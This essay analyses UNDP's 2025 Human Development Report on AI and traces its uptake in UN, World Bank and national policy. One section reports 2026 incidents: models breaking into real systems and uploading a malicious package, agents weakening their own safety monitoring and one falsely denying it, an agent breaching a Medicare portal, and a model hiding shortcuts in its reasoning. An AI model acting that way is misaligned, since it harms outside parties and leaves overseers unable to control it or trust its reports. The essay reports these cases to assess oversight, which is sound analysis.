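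This is a useful way to think about which work to keep for people, but it leaves out the problem of control. A machine could score highly on both scales and still act against its owner's wishes. The conclusion also depends on someone being able to make the decision. In chapter 5, HDRO describes how merely believing they are in a race can lead countries and companies to put speed before safety. If one developer stops and the others carry on, society as a whole has not stopped. HDRO does note that experts disagree about where current methods lead. Some expect potentially existential risks, while others expect progress to stall without new ideas.

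A box in the spotlight adds that even an AI that beat every individual at every task would fall short of humanity as a whole. In an example from the early 20th century, most fairgoers guessed the weight of an ox poorly, but their average guess was within 1% of the correct figure. HDRO thinks AI is unlikely to match this kind of collective intelligence, which depends on many different people exploring the physical world and sharing what they learn. The argument is less reassuring now that developers run AI agents in teams. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a proof of about 15,000 pages. But mathematics doesn't require exploring the physical world, so HDRO may still be right about fields that do.

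### Agents, audits and international rules

UNDP is more practical about AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. Unlike email or online banking, an agent may be hard to predict and understand, and its behaviour may change over time. UNDP's Human Development Report Office (HDRO) calls the capacity to act alone "agenticity", to distinguish it from human agency, and argues that more of it is not always better. A weather forecast has almost none but helps a farmer manage crops, while a fully autonomous weapon has a great deal and can take away every choice a person has. HDRO therefore advises people to start with simpler systems, automate rarely and leave time to check a decision before the system acts on it. It also says that restrictions may be necessary for systems that developers cannot align well enough with human wellbeing.

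Where a system is too complex to explain, HDRO recommends audits of how it behaves. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, says in a contribution that these audits should check for discrimination and human rights violations as well as technical performance.

The most useful material on serious risks is a table in chapter 5, based on Dennis (2024), that rates the case for international coordination in nine policy areas. The ratings depend on factors such as whether harm crosses borders and whether companies could avoid a rule by moving elsewhere. Five areas rate high overall: oversight of companies that provide computing power, tracing the origin of content, evaluating models, monitoring incidents and managing risk. Data privacy and bias mitigation rate low.

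The case for coordination is therefore strong in several areas close to AI safety and weak for bias, to which HDRO gives far more space. This is consistent, because countries can deal with bias through their own laws. The overview names only three of the five areas, leaving out incident monitoring and risk management. It also miswrites "compute provider oversight" as "computer-provided oversight", which sounds like supervision by computers.

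### What the incidents of 2026 show about control

Incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 complicate Steiner's claim that AI "does not act independently of us". *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

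Steiner's statement is defensible if it is about responsibility. People built the models, set the tasks and mistakenly connected the models to the internet, and they could have done all of this differently. He probably meant something like this, since he adds that AI "evolves through our decisions and our priorities". But the statement is wrong if it is about control, because the testers did not choose to attack real systems. Similarly, a dog's owner may be responsible for a bite she never ordered, even though the dog acted independently of her.

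Because of the misconfiguration, Anthropic's cases are easier to attribute to human error than two that OpenAI described. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. People gave the instructions in these cases too, but if the developer cannot explain the behaviour, it is hard to know which of its decisions it should change, and HDRO's emphasis on choice offers little help with that.

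An accident at Google raises doubts about one of HDRO's remedies, making AI systems explain themselves. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Written reasoning can evidently look better while becoming less informative, so auditors need to test what a system does as well as read its explanations.

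Grigera's question about who "we" are applies to these incidents too. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". People at an American company made the decisions that put the agent to work. Australian patients had no say in them, and their government could not respond for about three months. International incident monitoring, which is rated highly in HDRO's table but left out of its overview, might have shortened that delay.

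## Use of the report in UN and national policy

HDRO can recommend incident monitoring, subsidies or a say for workers, but only governments, employers and international bodies can introduce them. A minister praising the report at its launch is a much weaker use of it than a minister changing a tax because of it, so the table grades uses on four levels, with an imaginary labour ministry as the example.

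| Level | What counts | What the labour ministry would do |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A public body helps to launch the report, names it or summarises it | Send its minister to speak at a launch |
| Use of data | It cites the survey or the HDI figures for its own purposes | Quote the survey in a paper on jobs |
| Adoption | It takes over the argument or a recommendation and credits HDRO | Propose a "complementarity economy" and cite the report |
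| Traceable decision | It acts, and documents or officials link the action to the report | Introduce a subsidy, with the report among the reasons in its cabinet paper |

Similar wording without a citation does not count as use at any level, because two organisations can easily reach the same view independently. Use by UNDP counts for less than use by an outside body, since UNDP has reasons to promote the report.

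### Reuse inside UNDP

UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (December 2025), a report focused on Asia and the Pacific, is the clearest example of the data being reused. Its title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when parts of the West pulled far ahead of other regions. According to UNDP's press release, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), AI could widen gaps between countries in economic performance, people's capabilities and systems of government because countries start from such different positions.

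Abraham's Gulf News article, *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor*, gives several survey figures and says UNDP carried out the survey for the new regional report, but HDRO commissioned it for the 2025 Human Development Report. UNDP's *AI and Human Development* (2025) gives the same numbers of countries and languages. Abraham also calls the regional report UNDP's "new Human Development Report", so readers could easily mistake the two publications for one.

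In his list of findings, he writes that 60% foresee new job opportunities from AI and 12% fear job losses, whereas HDRO's headline figures were 61% and 51%. The 12% is probably the share who expected only automation. IISD gave a similar figure, 13%, for job losses in its summary of the 2025 report. If this is right, the comparison counts everyone who expected both outcomes as hopeful and none of them as worried. A government that took its figures from such an article would badly underestimate how many people expect AI to disrupt their work.

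The regional report also shares some of HDRO's outlook. Its lead author, Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics, wants societies to put "people first" rather than "technology first". But his team had its own research, including nine background papers that UNDP prepared with partners such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tsinghua University. The regional report gives more weight than HDRO's to what limits a country's choices. According to Abraham, about a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific have no internet access, and Afghanistan, the Maldives and Myanmar lack the electricity, connections and skills to benefit much from AI. This partly answers Grigera's question about whose choice it is. On the scale, the regional report is a use of data, and the shared outlook adds little because UNDP produced both reports.

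UNDP economists in Bangkok used the 2025 report within days of its release, in *Is human development progress stagnating in Asia-Pacific?* (Schellekens, Zhu and Gasper, 2025). The paper gives the report's full title, including the part about AI, but uses only its data, citing the slowdown in the HDI as "troubling news", and does not address its argument about AI.

HDRO's 2026 report is about people and nature, and neither UNDP's online summary of it nor Xinhua's story on its release mentions AI. A change of theme is normal for the series, but it gives HDRO less reason to check whether anyone has followed its advice on AI. UNDP still lists the AI survey in its online data centre next to the HDI, so researchers can keep using it. However, GeoPoll finished the interviews in January 2025, so the answers are quickly becoming out of date.

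### Similar arguments elsewhere in the UN

The UN has run a series of events called "AI and Human Development", which is also the name of HDRO's survey. It held meetings in Cairo, Mexico City, Xi'an and Rome and a closing event in New York in autumn 2026. The United Nations' *What does it mean to be human* reports that Amina J. Mohammed, the deputy secretary-general, encouraged people at the closing event to look beyond whether AI could eventually threaten humanity and ask how it is already affecting them. HDRO had shifted the focus in much the same way in 2025. But the UN's account of the event does not refer to the Human Development Report, and "human development" has been a standard UN term since 1990, so the shared name is not evidence that the events even mentioned the report.

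*People, Power, and AI* (June 2026), by Claire Melamed and Paul Ladd, comes much closer to HDRO's argument. Melamed works for the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, and Ladd for the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but the paper is not the official position of either body. They write that humanity "is not powerless in the face of technological change" and want governments to nudge employers towards uses of AI that create jobs. They also think the development goals that follow the current ones in 2030 should not try to predict AI's final effect on society, which HDRO also declined to forecast.

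Melamed and Ladd's reference list has no entry for UNDP, although it includes work by the ILO, UNESCO, UN Women and the World Health Organization. They cite Acemoğlu and his co-authors for the point that policy affects whether technology displaces workers or augments their tasks. They also call for competition regulators in different countries to work together, which goes further than HDRO did in an area where its remedies were weak. Their paper could be mistaken for an adoption of HDRO's framing, but they credit Acemoğlu, whose ideas HDRO had also used, so similar language is poor evidence of HDRO's influence.

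In July 2026 a group of UN experts warned that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, as Euronews reported in *Window to control AI is closing and it could widen inequality* (2026). UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* had made this its main theme seven months earlier. But the concern is older than both that report and the 2025 Human Development Report, since the ILO and the UN's technology envoy had published *Mind the AI Divide* in 2024. The similarity alone therefore does not show that the experts drew on UNDP's work.

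### The World Bank's report

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August 2026, covers much of the same ground as HDRO's report. In an overview heading, the Bank says AI's impacts depend on "the choices made today". The first chapter opens with two cases that fit HDRO's distinction between augmentation and automation. In Kenya, researchers gave maize farmers a chatbot for advice they had previously got from government officers' occasional visits. At an outsourcing firm in India, the same technology took over tasks from customer service staff.

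The two organisations also use some of the same words with different meanings. The Bank's "complements" are mostly the things AI needs to work well, such as electricity, internet access, skilled staff and data in local languages. HDRO's "complementarity" refers to people and AI working together. The Bank's summary does say that AI has "the potential to complement people", but many uses of the word in its report are unrelated to HDRO's idea.

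In the World Bank report, the reference lists for the overview and the first three chapters have no entry under UNDP, though the overview's list includes UNESCO and the World Health Organization. The lists also include work by Arvind Narayanan, who sat on HDRO's advisory board, and by Gmyrek and Berg, whose method HDRO used to estimate which jobs AI could affect. The World Bank and HDRO evidently read some of the same researchers, so they could have reached similar conclusions without reading each other's work. A UNDP citation could still appear in the other six chapters, most likely in chapter 4, which is about jobs.

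The Bank's advice may also be more useful to a ministry that wants to act. HDRO recommends using AI to adapt lessons to each pupil, while the Bank describes Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message and costs about $5 per student to run. In a randomised trial in Ghana, Rori raised mathematics scores by roughly the equivalent of a year of learning. A ministry can use a price and a trial result in a budget proposal more easily than a general aim. The Bank is more cautious about other uses, and says that few AI projects in health have been evaluated well enough to justify large-scale use. The Bank also lends money to governments, so it can promote its advice through loans, which HDRO cannot do.

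### National launches

Philippine officials took part in a launch of the report in June 2025. UNDP and the Philippine Human Development Network held the event at the headquarters of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the country's financial regulator, according to BusinessWorld (2025), whose account reads like a press release. Reynaldo Cancio of the government's planning department gave opening remarks. Javey Francisco, a commissioner at the regulator, said AI could help the agency detect fraud, assess risk and promote financial inclusion.

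Francisco described what the regulator hopes to do with AI, and BusinessWorld does not link these remarks to a recommendation from HDRO. Speakers cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study on how AI could affect Filipino jobs. It found that a third of workers in the Philippines are highly exposed to AI and that 61% of those jobs, or about a fifth of all jobs, could become more productive with it. BusinessWorld gives the country's HDI of 0.720 separately from the argument about AI. Senior officials attended the launch, but it counts only as a mention of the report because BusinessWorld reports no policy decision.

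There is less evidence of policy use in Uzbekistan. On a June 2025 web page titled *Human Development Report 2025. A Matter of Choice*, UNDP invites readers to download the overview and explore "insights shaping Uzbekistan's development future". The page names no ministry, law or programme that the insights have shaped. It is UNDP promotion, so it does not count as a mention by Uzbekistan's government.

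In Kyrgyzstan, such promotion made an old report look new. On 21 April 2026, UNDP (2026) announced in Bishkek that it "has published" the 2025 report, almost a year after the global launch. The next day, *UNDP report warns of slowing development, highlights AI potential* (2026), from the national news agency Kabar, presented it as a new release. Both texts put the slowdown in the HDI near the top. Kabar's article spread the report's message, but news coverage is not evidence that the government used the report.

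India's health minister cited the country's HDI in December 2026, when he welcomed its move into the "high" group. Such citations should count only as use of the HDI data, because a government can quote its HDI without having any view on whether employers should use AI to help workers.

### Why influence is hard to trace

The report's influence on policy is hard to trace, partly because HDRO's recommendations are so general. None of the three areas for action specifies how large a subsidy should be or when to introduce it. Almost any government with a training scheme and a plan for AI in schools could say it was following the advice, and a government could follow it closely without having heard of the report.

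The report is also not binding, and governments have no duty to disclose how they use it. Researchers can often check whether a government kept the promises it made in a treaty or loan agreement, but to link a policy to HDRO's advice, they have to find a government that chooses to acknowledge the influence.

Even when a government's policy closely matches the report, it is hard to tell whether the report influenced it, because earlier work made similar proposals. HDRO took the idea of "so-so AI" from Acemoğlu, who had argued for years that policy could steer technology towards helping workers. If a government now subsidised AI that helps workers, it could have got the idea from him, from the ILO or from its own trade unions.

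According to the World Bank, India's national AI programme gave the domestic developer Sarvam the chips to train a model for local languages. This looks like a good example of the "innovation with intent" that HDRO recommends, but it was under way before HDRO's report came out on 6 May 2025, so the report did not prompt it. The Bank's references include a Times of India article from 24 April about a likely grant to Sarvam.

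People can also pass ideas between the report and national policy without citing them. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, sat on the report's advisory board. If Rwanda adopted a policy that resembled one of the recommendations, she might have taken it from the report, or she might have suggested it to HDRO herself. Published documents would probably not show which had happened.

The best evidence that the report influenced national policy would be a government using a term or proposal distinctive to HDRO, such as the phrase "complementarity economy" or a national benchmark that tests what a model adds to human development. The evidence would be stronger if officials cited the report when they introduced the term or benchmark. Support for AI that helps workers is too common to be strong evidence of this influence.

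A reference to the report in UNDP's strategic plan would carry more weight than one in another UNDP publication, because the Executive Board must approve the plan. A reference would also carry weight in General Assembly resolutions and in declarations by the G20, BRICS and the AI summit that India hosted in 2026, because governments negotiate their wording. National AI strategies and parliamentary debates could show whether the argument has reached lawmakers. The launches and reports described here include no clear case of adoption and no decision traceable to the 2025 report, but they cannot show what those other documents contain. A ministry may well have cited HDRO in a strategy that drew no international attention.
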